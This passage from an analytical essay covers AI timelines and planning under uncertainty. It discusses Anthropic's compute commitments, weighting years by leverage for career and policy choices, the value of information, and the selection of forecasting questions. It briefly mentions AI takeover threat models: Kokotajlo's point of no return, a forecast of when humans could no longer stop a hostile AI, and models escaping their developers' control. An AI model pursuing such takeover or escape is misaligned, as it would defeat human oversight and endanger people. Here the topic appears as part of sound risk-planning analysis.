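Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026, made before its initial public offering, contains some evidence about the cost of ordering too little computing capacity. The company usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Most of the computers it used between July and September 2026 must therefore have been ordered in the first nine months of 2025, when its revenue was a small fraction of its 2026 level. Revenue in the July to September 2026 quarter was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion and nearly seven times the rate at the start of the year. Customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, and it bought $5 billion of short-term compute.

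Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that the company attributed the reversal mainly to short-term compute, which was significantly more expensive than capacity under multi-year contracts. But the quarter also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without it, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the compute shortage alone did not cause the operating loss. The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion has even less to do with compute, as most of the company's net losses this year come from a rise in the accounting value of its convertible notes.

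Only part of the $5 billion was the cost of ordering too little, because Anthropic would have paid something for the same capacity in advance and it earned revenue from the machines it rented. If the short-term price was twice the long-term one, the mistake cost $2.5 billion. That leaves out sales Anthropic couldn't make and research it had to postpone, which may well have cost more. Still, the company survived a large underestimate of demand with modest damage to its accounts, whereas Amodei's table of overestimates starts at $200 billion a year. The shortage reflects orders from 2025, so it doesn't show whether the orders Amodei was defending in February were too small.

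Anthropic has since ordered much more. By the end of September its spending commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, came to $895.4 billion. It expects to incur about $447.5 billion of that before December 2030, or roughly $107 billion a year, and its revenue would have to grow by a little over half to match that. All the commitments together, some of which run into the mid-2030s, come to less than one year of the purchase Amodei refused to make.

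Anthropic could still have ordered too much. Customers pay for what they use, while many of the company's infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic therefore lists slow growth among the risks to its ability to pay its debts. Anthropic also warns that some suppliers depend on outside financing, so its lead times depend partly on whether those suppliers can keep raising money. If they can't, Anthropic says, capacity under contract could arrive late, cost more or never arrive, as Shetti and Basil report in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*.

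### Which commitments Anthropic can leave

The $895.4 billion combines contracts that bind Anthropic very differently. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* describes the exit terms in the company's earlier October filing. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity, and can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract. Its agreement with SpaceX's AI business is worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. At full delivery the capacity costs about $3.1 billion a month, so from then on Anthropic is committed to only about $9 billion at any time.

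SpaceX can also cancel, and might do so just when computers are scarce and Anthropic needs them most. A contract that either side can cancel protects a buyer much more against a fall in demand than against a shortage. Anthropic seems to have signed long contracts for the demand it is fairly sure of and cancelable ones for part of the rest.

Paying in stages can make a commitment reversible for some parties but not others. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors lend $34.5 billion to buy Google chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. At any point, nearly all the money they have lent is backed by delivered machines, which could repay part of it. Anthropic, however, can't walk away from the lease if demand is lower than expected.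 Before treating a staged plan as cautious, a planner should check which party can stop between stages.

### 2027 or 2030

For Anthropic's purchases, one year can decide whether the company survives. But Sarma and colleagues say in a footnote that whether artificial general intelligence arrives in 2027 or 2030 is "a distinction of limited operational consequence" for decision-makers. By that they mean, roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They were writing in early 2026, after Kokotajlo had revised his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030, and they argued that this revision mattered less than the general shift toward nearer dates over the previous five years.

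The two views are compatible because they concern different purchases. Sarma and colleagues mostly have in mind lasting public capacities, such as expertise in testing models. If a government prepares for 2027 and the technology arrives in 2030, it has paid for three years of readiness before it needed them. For the evaluation unit, that would waste around $120 million, but this is less than the $400 million of damage the unit could prevent, and the government would still have a working unit in 2030. If Anthropic had ordered $1 trillion of compute a year for the end of 2027 and the revenue had come in 2030, it would have gone bankrupt long before then. The order would have been for particular machines on a particular date, and Anthropic would have owed the money whether or not it had customers.

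The remark can hold even for a measure with a narrow window. If the agency decides in December 2026, its window runs from June 2028 to June 2029. A capability that arrives in 2027 comes before the window and one that arrives in 2030 comes after it, so someone certain of either date would see no gain from starting now. The case for the unit depends on the chance that the capability arrives within the window, and people could argue at length over 2027 versus 2030 without addressing that chance.

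The remark is too strong as a general rule, though, and other parts of the same review count against it. Sarma and colleagues say that if the leaders of AI laboratories are right about arrival within one to four years, governments would have to do much of the preparation far faster or might find it was too late. A government with one year left should spend its money on borrowed testers and emergency agreements with developers, while one with four years can train its own staff. Sarma and colleagues also address the remark to decision-makers in general, and elsewhere they include AI laboratories in that group. A laboratory could be bankrupt by 2028 if it took the remark as advice on when to have its data centers delivered.

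## Choosing the event to forecast and weighting the years

A forecast can cover the right months and still mislead the agency if it predicts the date of the wrong event. The agency has been asking when a dangerous capability will arrive, which could mean the day an AI company first has a model with that capability or the day it releases the model. Suppose the unit's job is to test models before release, and the $500 million of damage can happen only after release. Suppose also that the early and late forecasters were predicting when the model would first exist inside a company, and that companies release such models about six months after building them. A model built in month 14 would then come out in month 20, and the unit would be open by then only if the agency started it now. A planner who mistook month 14 for the release date would think the model was coming too early for the unit to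 help.

The agency should instead count the chance that a company builds the model between months 12 and 24. If the probability is spread evenly within each column of the forecasters' table, that chance is 24% for the early forecaster and 11% for the late one, both still above the 10% switch point. If companies wait a year before release, the relevant months are 6 to 18 and the figures are 33% and 7%. Only the early forecaster is then above the switch point, so the two disagree about the unit, although they agreed when the agency treated the same numbers as forecasts of release.

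The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that AI companies have internal models more powerful than their public ones. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) If the danger is that someone steals the model or that it escapes its developer's control, the date to forecast is when the model is built, and a unit that tests models just before release is probably the wrong response.

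### What the date of AGI leaves out

Most arguments about timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is a poor guide to choices like the agency's. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would have no implications for businesses, developers or policymakers, because no threshold of capability brings sudden effects. That is persuasive for a hospital deciding when to retrain its staff, since the hospital can watch what the available tools do. It is less persuasive for the agency, because one model with one dangerous skill could do the damage long before most firms had adopted AI. Even so, the agency doesn't need a date for AGI, because it can forecast when a model will have that skill.

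The philosopher Toby Ord defends vague terms of this kind in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can't say exactly when they enter the cloud, but they can still rope themselves together beforehand, and the idea becomes less useful only once they are inside it. Ord forecasts "transformative AI", which loosely means AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord chose this event because most plans need to have their effect before it.

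Critics complained that nobody could verify such an event. Ord replied that if the planner used a verifiable event, such as AI able to replace 99% of remote workers, they would need another forecast to connect it to what matters. He added that the date would depend on how hard the last 1% of jobs turned out to be. That seems a fair reason for someone planning a career to accept a vague event. But an agency that has to defend its budget to auditors may need a verifiable one, even if it fits the purpose less well.

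The candidate events can be far apart in time. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, then estimates how long after it several other events would follow.

| Event | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
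| AI actually does half of those jobs | within 3 years of that | within 10 years | no estimate |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | within 1 year | within 4 years | within 10 years |
| Humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | within 3 years | within 10 years | within 50 years |

A labor ministry planning help for displaced office workers needs the second row. If it planned around the median for AGI, it might have the program ready a decade before most of those workers needed it, which would be expensive but not disastrous. Waiting for job losses as a sign that AI was becoming powerful would be a worse mistake, because Alexander thinks superhuman AI will probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy.

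Someone working to prevent a catastrophe needs to forecast when their work can no longer help. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), calls this the *point of no return* and argues that it could come years before the usual milestones. Suppose a company has a superhuman system that nobody knows how to make safe, and its rivals are about to build their own. An AI takeover might still be years away, but there may be no time left to persuade the rivals. Or suppose much weaker systems earn so much money that no government dares to slow them down. Alexander's point of no return comes after AGI because it depends on how powerful AI has become, but Kokotajlo's could come much earlier because it depends on whether the people trying to reduce the risk still have any influence. Kokotajlo adds that they might lose it gradually over several years, in which case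 planners have to consider how much can still be decided in each year instead of relying on a single date.

### From a median date to weighted years

Trevor Levin, of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, turns this idea into a calculation in Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* (2026). He asks whether someone would do more to make the arrival of advanced AI go well by taking a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 or by starting an entry-level policy job straight away. He assumes that the degree would make each later year of work 40% more useful, and that this benefit would end after 2036.

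The crudest method uses a median date. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033 and work after that doesn't count, taking the job gives seven years of work. Taking the degree gives five years, each worth 1.4, which also totals seven, so the two options tie.

But the two options tie only if AI arrives on the median date. If it arrived at the end of 2028, the student would have given up two years of work and gained nothing. If it arrived after 2036, the degree would be worth eight years at 1.4, or 11.2, compared with ten for the job. A planner with a distribution over arrival dates can weight each result by its probability. When Levin does this, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

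Levin then uses the dates of the most important decisions about transformative AI instead of the date it arrives. Companies and governments have probably made some of these decisions already, and will make others shortly before or after AI becomes dangerous. If humanity survives that period, it will still have to decide what to do with the technology. Levin takes the dates from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, who thought there was a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. Greenblatt expected the important decisions to come later. He assigned 15% of their total importance to the years before 2029, 25% to 2029–32, 20% to 2033–36 and 40% to the years after that.

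Someone who takes the job works through the 15% before 2029 and the 45% from 2029 to 2036, for a total of 60. Someone who takes the degree misses the 15% but multiplies the 45% by 1.4, for a total of 63, which is 5% higher. Levin calls this more decisive than the previous result, though it is still a small margin for a two-year commitment.

The last step accounts for *leverage*, how much difference a person's effort makes if events happen at a given time. Levin cites two reasons from Greenblatt to think effort matters more if AI comes soon. Few people are working on the problem now, but in a slower world many more would join them, including heads of government. People can also target their work better for a near future, because they probably know which countries, companies and techniques will matter. Levin therefore multiplies the importance of the years before 2029 by 3, leaves 2029–36 unchanged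 and divides the importance of later years by 3.

| Period | Importance of decisions | Leverage weight | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–32 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–36 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

The job now scores 45 + 45, or 90, and replaces the degree as the better choice. The degree still scores 63 because the student is in class during the most heavily weighted years.

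### How much the leverage weight decides

Levin doesn't calculate the switch point, but it follows from these figures. Let *k* be the weight on the years before 2029. The job gains 15*k* from those years, and the degree gains 0.4 × 45, or 18, from the years after. The two gains are equal when *k* is 18/15, or 1.2. If work before 2029 counts more than 1.2 times as much as work in 2029–36, the person should take the job.

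The weight on the years after 2036 doesn't affect the calculation, because Levin assumes that the degree no longer helps by then. Even if the benefit were permanent, the degree would gain only another 0.4 × 13, or about 5, and the switch point would rise only to about 1.6.

A very different timeline also changes the switch point little. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with a 10% chance of arrival within three years and about 20% within five. Interpolating between those figures gives roughly 10% before 2029 and 35% in 2029–36. If the important decisions followed the same dates, the switch point would be (0.4 × 35)/10, or 1.4, compared with 1.2 under Greenblatt's dates. That difference is small relative to the range of leverage weights that informed people defend, from below 1 to 3 or more. A student who finds both sets of dates plausible should spend less time on timelines and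 more on whether early work matters more.

That estimate needs close scrutiny. Levin adapted the weights from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and warns that they may be totally wrong. The argument for giving early years some extra weight is much stronger than the argument for a weight of 3 in particular, but the choice requires a weight of only 1.2.

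If the dates move close enough to the present, though, leverage stops mattering. The forecasts in Levin's table predate METR's report on Anthropic, which estimated that progress there was about twice its historical rate. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. If the student came to believe that 40% of the important decisions would fall before 2029 and 30% in 2029–36, the switch point would drop to 0.3, and the job would be better unless early work counted for less than a third as much as later work.

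### Whether to favor the early years

Ord thinks planners should have broad timelines, rather than short or long ones, because well-informed people disagree so much and most of them are individually very uncertain. Ord's example is Kokotajlo, whose distribution at the time for when AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by that point. Its middle 80% ran from 2027 to after 2050. It implied a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. By Kokotajlo's estimate, someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have had a 65% chance of planning for the wrong term.

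Ord therefore gives different advice to different groups. He thinks governments, universities and civil society should do much more to prepare for early arrival. They shouldn't pick whichever date suits them from the credible range, and they can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until it is too late for anything but crude measures. People who already work on AI safety may be focusing too much on early arrival and neglecting slow projects, such as founding a research field or an organization. The leading companies, techniques and governments could be different by 2035, which would make plans that depend on today's details less useful.

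Ord's example of a slow project is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. A project that paid off immediately would keep all its value, so the book has to be 1.25 times as good to be worth choosing instead.

This leaves out leverage, which Ord discusses separately and thinks can matter more than the chance of being late. Under Levin's method, if the one in five chance of early arrival gets three times the weight, it counts for 60 and later arrival counts for 80, so the book has to be 140/80, or 1.75 times as good. Some books would be that good. Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, and guesses that an option that takes five to ten years to produce results would still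 be best about half the time, even after accounting for timelines. The argument holds for people with an unusually good slow project, and for funders, who can pay for fast and slow projects together.

Greenblatt agrees that the distribution should be wide but thinks most people should focus on short timelines anyway. Greenblatt adds two reasons to the ones Levin borrowed. The first is that early arrival is more dangerous, so good work can remove more risk. The second is that work aimed at an early date will usually stay useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late date tends to be less useful if AI comes early. The second reason seems right for a research group, which could turn to slower problems in 2030 with more experience than it has now, but doubtful for public warnings. Ord expects that if a widely reported date passes without incident, people will dismiss whoever gave it. An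 AI company could also use short timelines to justify racing ahead, and it couldn't undo that if the timelines proved wrong. Greenblatt's advice therefore suits experienced people who can do useful work within a year or two and change direction afterwards.

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare leverage in worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For someone trying to stop AI from taking over, they multiply how much that person can reduce the risk of takeover by how good the future would be if takeover didn't happen. Most discussions of leverage consider only the reduction in risk. The value of a future without takeover could also differ between the three worlds, because a very sudden transition might leave a handful of people in control of everything, while a late one might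 give more influence to authoritarian governments.

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of a future without takeover by multiplying the chances of avoiding several other failures, such as extreme concentration of power or a global catastrophe. Taylor's result was 0.21 for the 2027 world and 0.27 for the 2035 world, and MacAskill's was 0.044 and 0.068. On these figures, and ignoring which world is more likely, a person should concentrate on the 2027 world only if they could reduce takeover risk there by 29% more (Taylor) or 54% more (MacAskill) than in the 2035 world.

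If Levin's weight of 3 measures only how much risk the student could remove, the same correction applies, and the switch point rises from 1.2 to about 1.5 on Taylor's figures or 1.8 on MacAskill's. The job is still the better choice at a weight of 3, but a weight of 1.5 would no longer clearly favor it. MacAskill and Taylor warn against relying on their numbers and admit that estimates made on another day might have ranked the 2027 world highest.

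MacAskill and Taylor give different advice to different groups. They think researchers and policymakers who already know the subject should probably concentrate on short timelines, because skilled people would then be the scarce resource. Funders should look toward 2035, because nobody could spend tens of billions of dollars well within a year. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing AI-assisted coups, should tentatively look to 2045, because their work matters only if AI doesn't take over, which MacAskill and Taylor think is more likely with more time. Greenblatt is most sympathetic to this last argument for favoring long timelines, but doubts that so much work should go into improving the future or that long timelines offer more leverage there.

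Oscar Delaney has collected the main reasons for and against focusing on short timelines, and two of them depend on beliefs about risk as well as dates. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both think there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early. The optimist might put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if AI arrives early and 5% if it arrives late. The total risk is then 14%, and early arrival accounts for 10 of those 14 points, so the optimist should work on short timelines. The pessimist might put the same two chances at 95% and 80%. Humanity then survives in only 17% of cases, and late arrival accounts for 16 of those 17 points, so the pessimist might reasonably work on improving the futures where AI arrives late.

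Delaney also lists considerations that differ from person to person. A student's influence is still growing, so it would be greater in a later transition, and some projects, such as building a movement or negotiating certain treaties, have steps that must happen in sequence. But it is easier to switch from urgent work to slow work than the reverse. Delaney concludes that people with identical timelines should specialize differently, with staff at the leading AI companies concentrating on the next few years and high-school students on later ones. This advice, like Ord's portfolio, is meant for dividing work across a whole field. Someone who has narrowed their options to two gets more from a calculation like Levin's.

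### Choices that may not need a date

Some people think AGI timelines receive too much attention. *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* estimates that people have spent at least dozens of person-years on them, and possibly thousands. It grants that timelines could affect whether someone seeks influence now or builds skills for later, which research to pursue, and whether a policy that takes decades is worth considering.

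John Wentworth, who works on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, disputes the second of these in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022). He estimates that researchers could implement, test and deploy their best current idea in about 18 months, and probably in less than six. He argues that if AGI is further off than that, they should be improving their basic understanding and looking for better ideas, whether it is 10 years away or 100. Training new researchers takes longer, so the date matters for that decision if AGI is up to about five years away.

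The claim is about lead times, and it explains why a dispute over whether the date is 2040 or 2060 needn't affect what a laboratory studies this year. Critics replied that the date is also evidence about what kind of AI will arrive. AI that arrives soon will probably resemble today's models, so studying them closely makes sense, but methods that work on them may fail on whatever has replaced them in 30 years. Wentworth agreed that the kind of AI matters a great deal but thought researchers should forecast it directly, which is better when they can.

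Some forecasts now fall within Wentworth's thresholds. Eighteen months from December 2026 is June 2028, and Lifland and colleagues think AI could well outdo top experts before then. A researcher who believes them has to decide now whether to prepare the best existing method for use or keep looking for a better one. Wentworth's claim still holds for anyone who sees little chance of AI outdoing top experts before mid-2028.

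Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, claims more broadly that a strong intervention doesn't depend on timelines, and that a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. Her intervention is an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models until it is safe to continue. She has seen people treat a median date as a deadline, giving up projects that might have been most useful in 2029 and spending months looking for faster but worse ones. Ord's book and Levin's distribution both support her on that point, since a project that is most useful after the median date can still be the best one available.

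The demand for a pause is robust in Elmore's sense if the danger is already well past the point where a pause is justified, as she believes it has been for years. Changing a forecast by another few months wouldn't matter in that case. But a pause delays whatever good AI would do, so the case for it depends on a rough timeline. Elmore's claim therefore holds for choosing a goal once someone is convinced of the danger, but it can't do much to convince a person who thinks the danger is decades away.

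Some choices in running the campaign do depend on dates, including how quickly to spend its money. If the crucial decisions come before January 2029, the present American administration will make them, and an activist choosing which party to get to know might do best with the Republicans. If they come later, the choice is much more open. The researcher Carl Shulman has raised a harder problem, that pressing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest and a pause would matter most. If he is right, campaigners need to know roughly when that moment will come. Elmore thinks nobody can time a campaign that finely, and that a movement gains influence by using what it has, in which case campaigners should push now whatever the date.

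## What a better forecast is worth

At a 25% chance that the dangerous capability arrives in its decision window, the agency should start the unit now. But there is a 75% chance that the capability won't arrive in that window and the extra $40 million will be wasted. A certain forecast would let the agency avoid that expense if the capability wasn't coming. The most the agency should pay for such a forecast is the *value of perfect information*, a standard tool of decision analysis. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) explains this tool and ways to value less certain evidence.

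Starting now costs $65 million on average, which is the $40 million plus a one in four chance of the $100 million of damage that the unit fails to prevent. Waiting costs a quarter of $500 million, or $125 million. With perfect information the agency would pay $140 million if the capability was coming and nothing if it wasn't, an average of $35 million. The information is therefore worth 65 − 35, or $30 million. In general,

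value of perfect information = minₐ E[cost(*a*, *s*)] − E[minₐ cost(*a*, *s*)]

Here *a* is an option, *s* is a state, E is an average weighted by probability, and minₐ gives the cost of the cheapest option. In the first term the agency chooses one option for all states, and in the second it chooses after learning the state. If the same option is cheapest in every state, the two terms are equal and the information is worth nothing.

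The value of a better forecast depends on the probability the agency starts from. Perfect information is worth about $7 million if the chance of arrival is 2%, $16 million if it is 60%, and at most $36 million, at the switch point of 10%. It is worth most there because the agency otherwise has no reason to prefer either option. A slightly better probability estimate is worth little near the switch point, since a wrong choice there costs little on average.

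### Learning one thing at a time

Most decisions depend on several unknowns. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" showed how to value learning one of them while the rest stay uncertain. *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* (2016) retells Howard's example, in which a construction company bids for a government contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The problem is to work out how much the company should pay a spy, ignoring ethics, to learn the lowest rival bid.

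Suppose the company thinks its cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anything from $0 to $2 million. Its best bid is $1.25 million, which earns $281,000 on average. If it knew the lowest rival bid, it would bid just below the rival whenever the rival's bid was above its own average cost of $500,000, and its average profit would double. The spy is therefore worth up to $281,000. An accountant who told the company its exact cost would be worth only about $10,000, because the best bid would move a little, to between $1 million and $1.5 million.

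For an uncertain quantity *X*, the formula becomes

value of perfect information about *X* = minₐ E[cost] − E[minₐ E[cost | *X*]]

where E[cost | *X*] is the average cost once *X* is known. The agency can use it to rank its own unknowns. The ranges in the next table are invented, but each averages out to the figure the agency has been using.

| Uncertain quantity | What the agency thinks | Value of knowing it |
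|---|---|---|
| Whether the capability arrives in the window | 25% chance | $30 million |
| Whether developers act on the unit's findings | 80% chance; the unit prevents the whole loss if they do and none of it if they don't | $8 million |
| Loss without the unit | $300 million or $700 million, equally likely | nothing |
| Extra cost of starting now | $30 million (75% chance) or $70 million (25%) | nothing |

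There is a one in five chance the agency would learn that developers would ignore the unit. It would then save $40 million by waiting, so finding out is worth $8 million. The loss is uncertain by a factor of more than two, but the agency has no reason to investigate it, because even a $300 million loss justifies the unit.

Learning two things together can be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. Knowing either the loss or the extra cost alone is worth nothing, but knowing both is worth $1.25 million, because waiting is $10 million cheaper in the one case in eight where the loss is small and the extra cost is high. Knowing both whether the capability will arrive and whether developers will listen is worth $32 million, less than the $38 million sum of their separate values, because the second answer is useless if the capability isn't coming. A planner who ranks unknowns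 one by one should therefore also check the pairs that seem likely to matter together.

The ranking also leaves out how hard each answer is to get. The agency can't know for certain when a capability will arrive, but it might learn much of what it needs to know about developers in a month by asking existing evaluators what happened after they reported a problem. The $8 million question could then be the better one to pursue.

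### Studies that leave some doubt

A real study usually leaves the agency with a new probability. Ponssard (1974), in *A Note on Information Value Theory for Experiments Defined in Extensive Form*, defines an experiment by the probabilities it might lead to and the chance of each. Weighted by their chances, those probabilities must average to the present one, so an agency that expects a study to raise its estimate on average should raise it now.

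Suppose the agency could commission a study of benchmark trends that has a one in three chance of raising its probability to 45% and a two in three chance of lowering it to 15%. The average is 25%, which matches its current probability, as it should. Both results are above the switch point of 10%, so the agency would start the unit either way, and the study is worth nothing.

Now suppose specialists could instead run a laboratory trial that gives today's models the hardest steps of the dangerous task. The models would pass 90% of the time if the capability is going to arrive in the window, and 20% of the time if it isn't. The trial would have a 37.5% chance of a pass, which would raise the agency's probability to 60%, and a 62.5% chance of a failure, which would lower it to 4%.

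The agency would start the unit after a pass, at an average cost of $100 million, and wait after a failure, at an average cost of $20 million. Weighted by the chances of the two results, the expected cost is $50 million, $15 million less than starting now without the trial. The saving comes entirely from the failures, because a pass would not change the agency's decision to start the unit.

Raiffa and Schlaifer call this the expected value of sample information. Its formula is the one for a single quantity, with *X* replaced by the study's result. Course notes from Linköping University define the study's *expected net gain* as this value minus the study's price. If the trial cost $5 million, the agency's expected net gain from commissioning it would be $10 million.

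### Why the size of an update misleads

People tend to judge a study by how much it might change their minds. The table adds two more possible studies to the agency's list. The third column uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

| Possible results | Average change in the probability | Share of uncertainty removed | Value to the agency |
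|---|---|---|---|
| 45% or 15% (the benchmark study) | 13 points | 9% | nothing |
| 60% or 4% (the laboratory trial) | 26 points | 36% | $15 million |
| 95% (one chance in eight) or 15% | 17.5 points | 30% | nothing |
| 30% (four chances in five) or 5% | 8 points | 6% | $4 million |

The study that might return 95% could leave the agency almost certain that the capability was coming, but this wouldn't change its plans because it is already preparing. The study with the smallest average effect is worth $4 million because a result of 5% would stop the agency from building a unit it probably doesn't need. An agency should look for evidence that could change its plans, such as evidence that the danger is unlikely if it intends to act, or likely if it intends to wait.

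The ranking of the studies depends on the decision. Suppose the agency were considering a measure for the same window that cost $30 million and prevented $100 million of damage. Its switch point would be 30%, so at 25% the agency would not adopt it. The benchmark study would then be worth $5 million, because a result of 45% would lead the agency to adopt the measure, and the study in the last row would be worth nothing.

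### Questions scored by how far they move beliefs

Forecasters have begun to choose their questions by a measure of this kind. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. In sessions of about an hour, they asked each person to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000. They then asked for events at least 10% likely that would change this estimate a lot, usually one for each of three dates before 2100.

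The team turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the team used their judgments to choose a shorter list. The same forecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question on that list. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. For comparison, the team collected similar judgments on ten of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

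The interview questions due to be settled by 2030 were on average nine times more informative than the popular ones (*p* = .025). For 2050 to 2070 the ratio was eleven, but this result was not statistically significant because there were so few forecasters. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the popular questions were an easy comparison in one respect, because forecasting sites don't try to pick questions for what they reveal about something else.

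"Informative" here means the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average, as in the table's third column. The best of the 2030 questions scored 3.55%. It was about whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet. The best of the popular questions, about whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%. Even a ninefold improvement therefore leaves nearly all the uncertainty. One forecaster's strong opinion also accounted for much of the 3.55% score.

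How informative people find a question depends heavily on what they already believe. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average, while a separate group of 11 concerned experts put it at about 17%. The experts' most informative question was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070, which scored nearly 15% with them and 0.4% with the superforecasters.

The measure's main limitation is that it scores how far an answer would move someone's belief about extinction, and the forecasters had no decision to make. A superforecaster who learned that AI systems had shut millions of people out of their bank accounts might raise their estimate from 0.25% to 3%. Whether an agency should do anything differently depends on the switch point of the policy it is considering. An answer may also come too late. An agency whose budget closes this year can't use an answer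 that comes in 2030, though a government that reviews its plan every year could. McCaslin and colleagues expect high-scoring questions to be more useful for decisions, which is reasonable where the outcome they chose bears on the decision. Their outline for a complete project comes closer to what an agency needs, because it also asks forecasters which policies would reduce the risk most and at what cost.

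A shift in belief can be hard to act on, as one exchange about the study shows. A reader asked why the experts thought extinction more likely after a warning like the bank-account one, when such a shock might frighten governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had judged each question, and that these experts might not expect this kind of warning to prompt a strong response. The warning could be evidence that AI is dangerous and also lead to better policy. The score combines the two effects, but a planner deciding how to respond to a warning needs to know them separately.

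### Cheaper ways to find the questions

Interviews are expensive, and experts who happily talked for an hour were much less willing to fill in probabilities afterwards. The institute has since tried a lighter method with its panel of AI experts. According to a reply under *Introducing LEAP*, which describes the panel, the organizers asked members to list, for example, the cognitive limitations of AI, then used the most common answers to write a forecasting question for the next round.

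Language models could also propose the questions. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), three of whose authors work at the institute, gave eight models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and had them propose, for each one, a smaller question that would be answered within a given 30-day period. The score was the average move in the market price, in bits (the unit of entropy), around the time the answer became known. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.016. Moments chosen at random scored 0.007, and the largest move in each period, which nobody could have picked in advance, averaged 0.129. Scores were closely correlated with the models' general ability, so newer models probably do better.

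A question's wording strongly affected its score. One market was on whether items stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question on whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 generated one on whether they would arrest and charge a suspect. The market moved sharply after the arrests but barely moved when charges followed four days later, so the first question scored 0.135 bits and the second 0.002. Similarly, an agency that waits for formal confirmation of a capability may find that the useful news came earlier.

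Asking a model what a forecast depends on seems to work badly. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the factual questions on which repeated forecasts of the same event would disagree, then had models make the forecasts and looked for the actual disagreements. Across 59 college basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus, the predicted and actual questions matched less often than they would have if the two lists had been pooled and split at random. This shows that the lists differed in content, but not that the predicted questions were useless. Before one game, a model expected the outcome to depend on free throws, but the forecasts disagreed about how well one team had defended in an earlier match. An agency would probably learn more by collecting several independent forecasts and comparing their reasons than by asking for a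 list of key questions. It would still have to check which disagreements affected its choice.

### The time that forecasting takes

Waiting for a forecast often costs more than the forecast itself. Suppose the laboratory trial takes three months and the agency waits for the result before starting. If the models pass, the unit opens in month 21 instead of month 18. With the 60% chance of arrival spread evenly over the window, the capability has a 15% chance of arriving in those three months, so the delay causes an expected $60 million in damage that the unit would have prevented. Starting later saves $10 million, which leaves an expected net loss of $50 million. The models have a 37.5% chance of passing, so the average loss from waiting is about $19 million, more than the $15 million that the trial is worth. Even if the trial were free, the agency would do better to start at once unless the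 result came within about ten weeks.

The agency can avoid most of this loss by starting the cheap, slow steps, recruiting and clearances, while the trial runs. These cost $8 million in the first year, so three months would cost about $2 million, and the agency would waste that money only if the models failed. With this early start, the trial would still be worth nearly $14 million.

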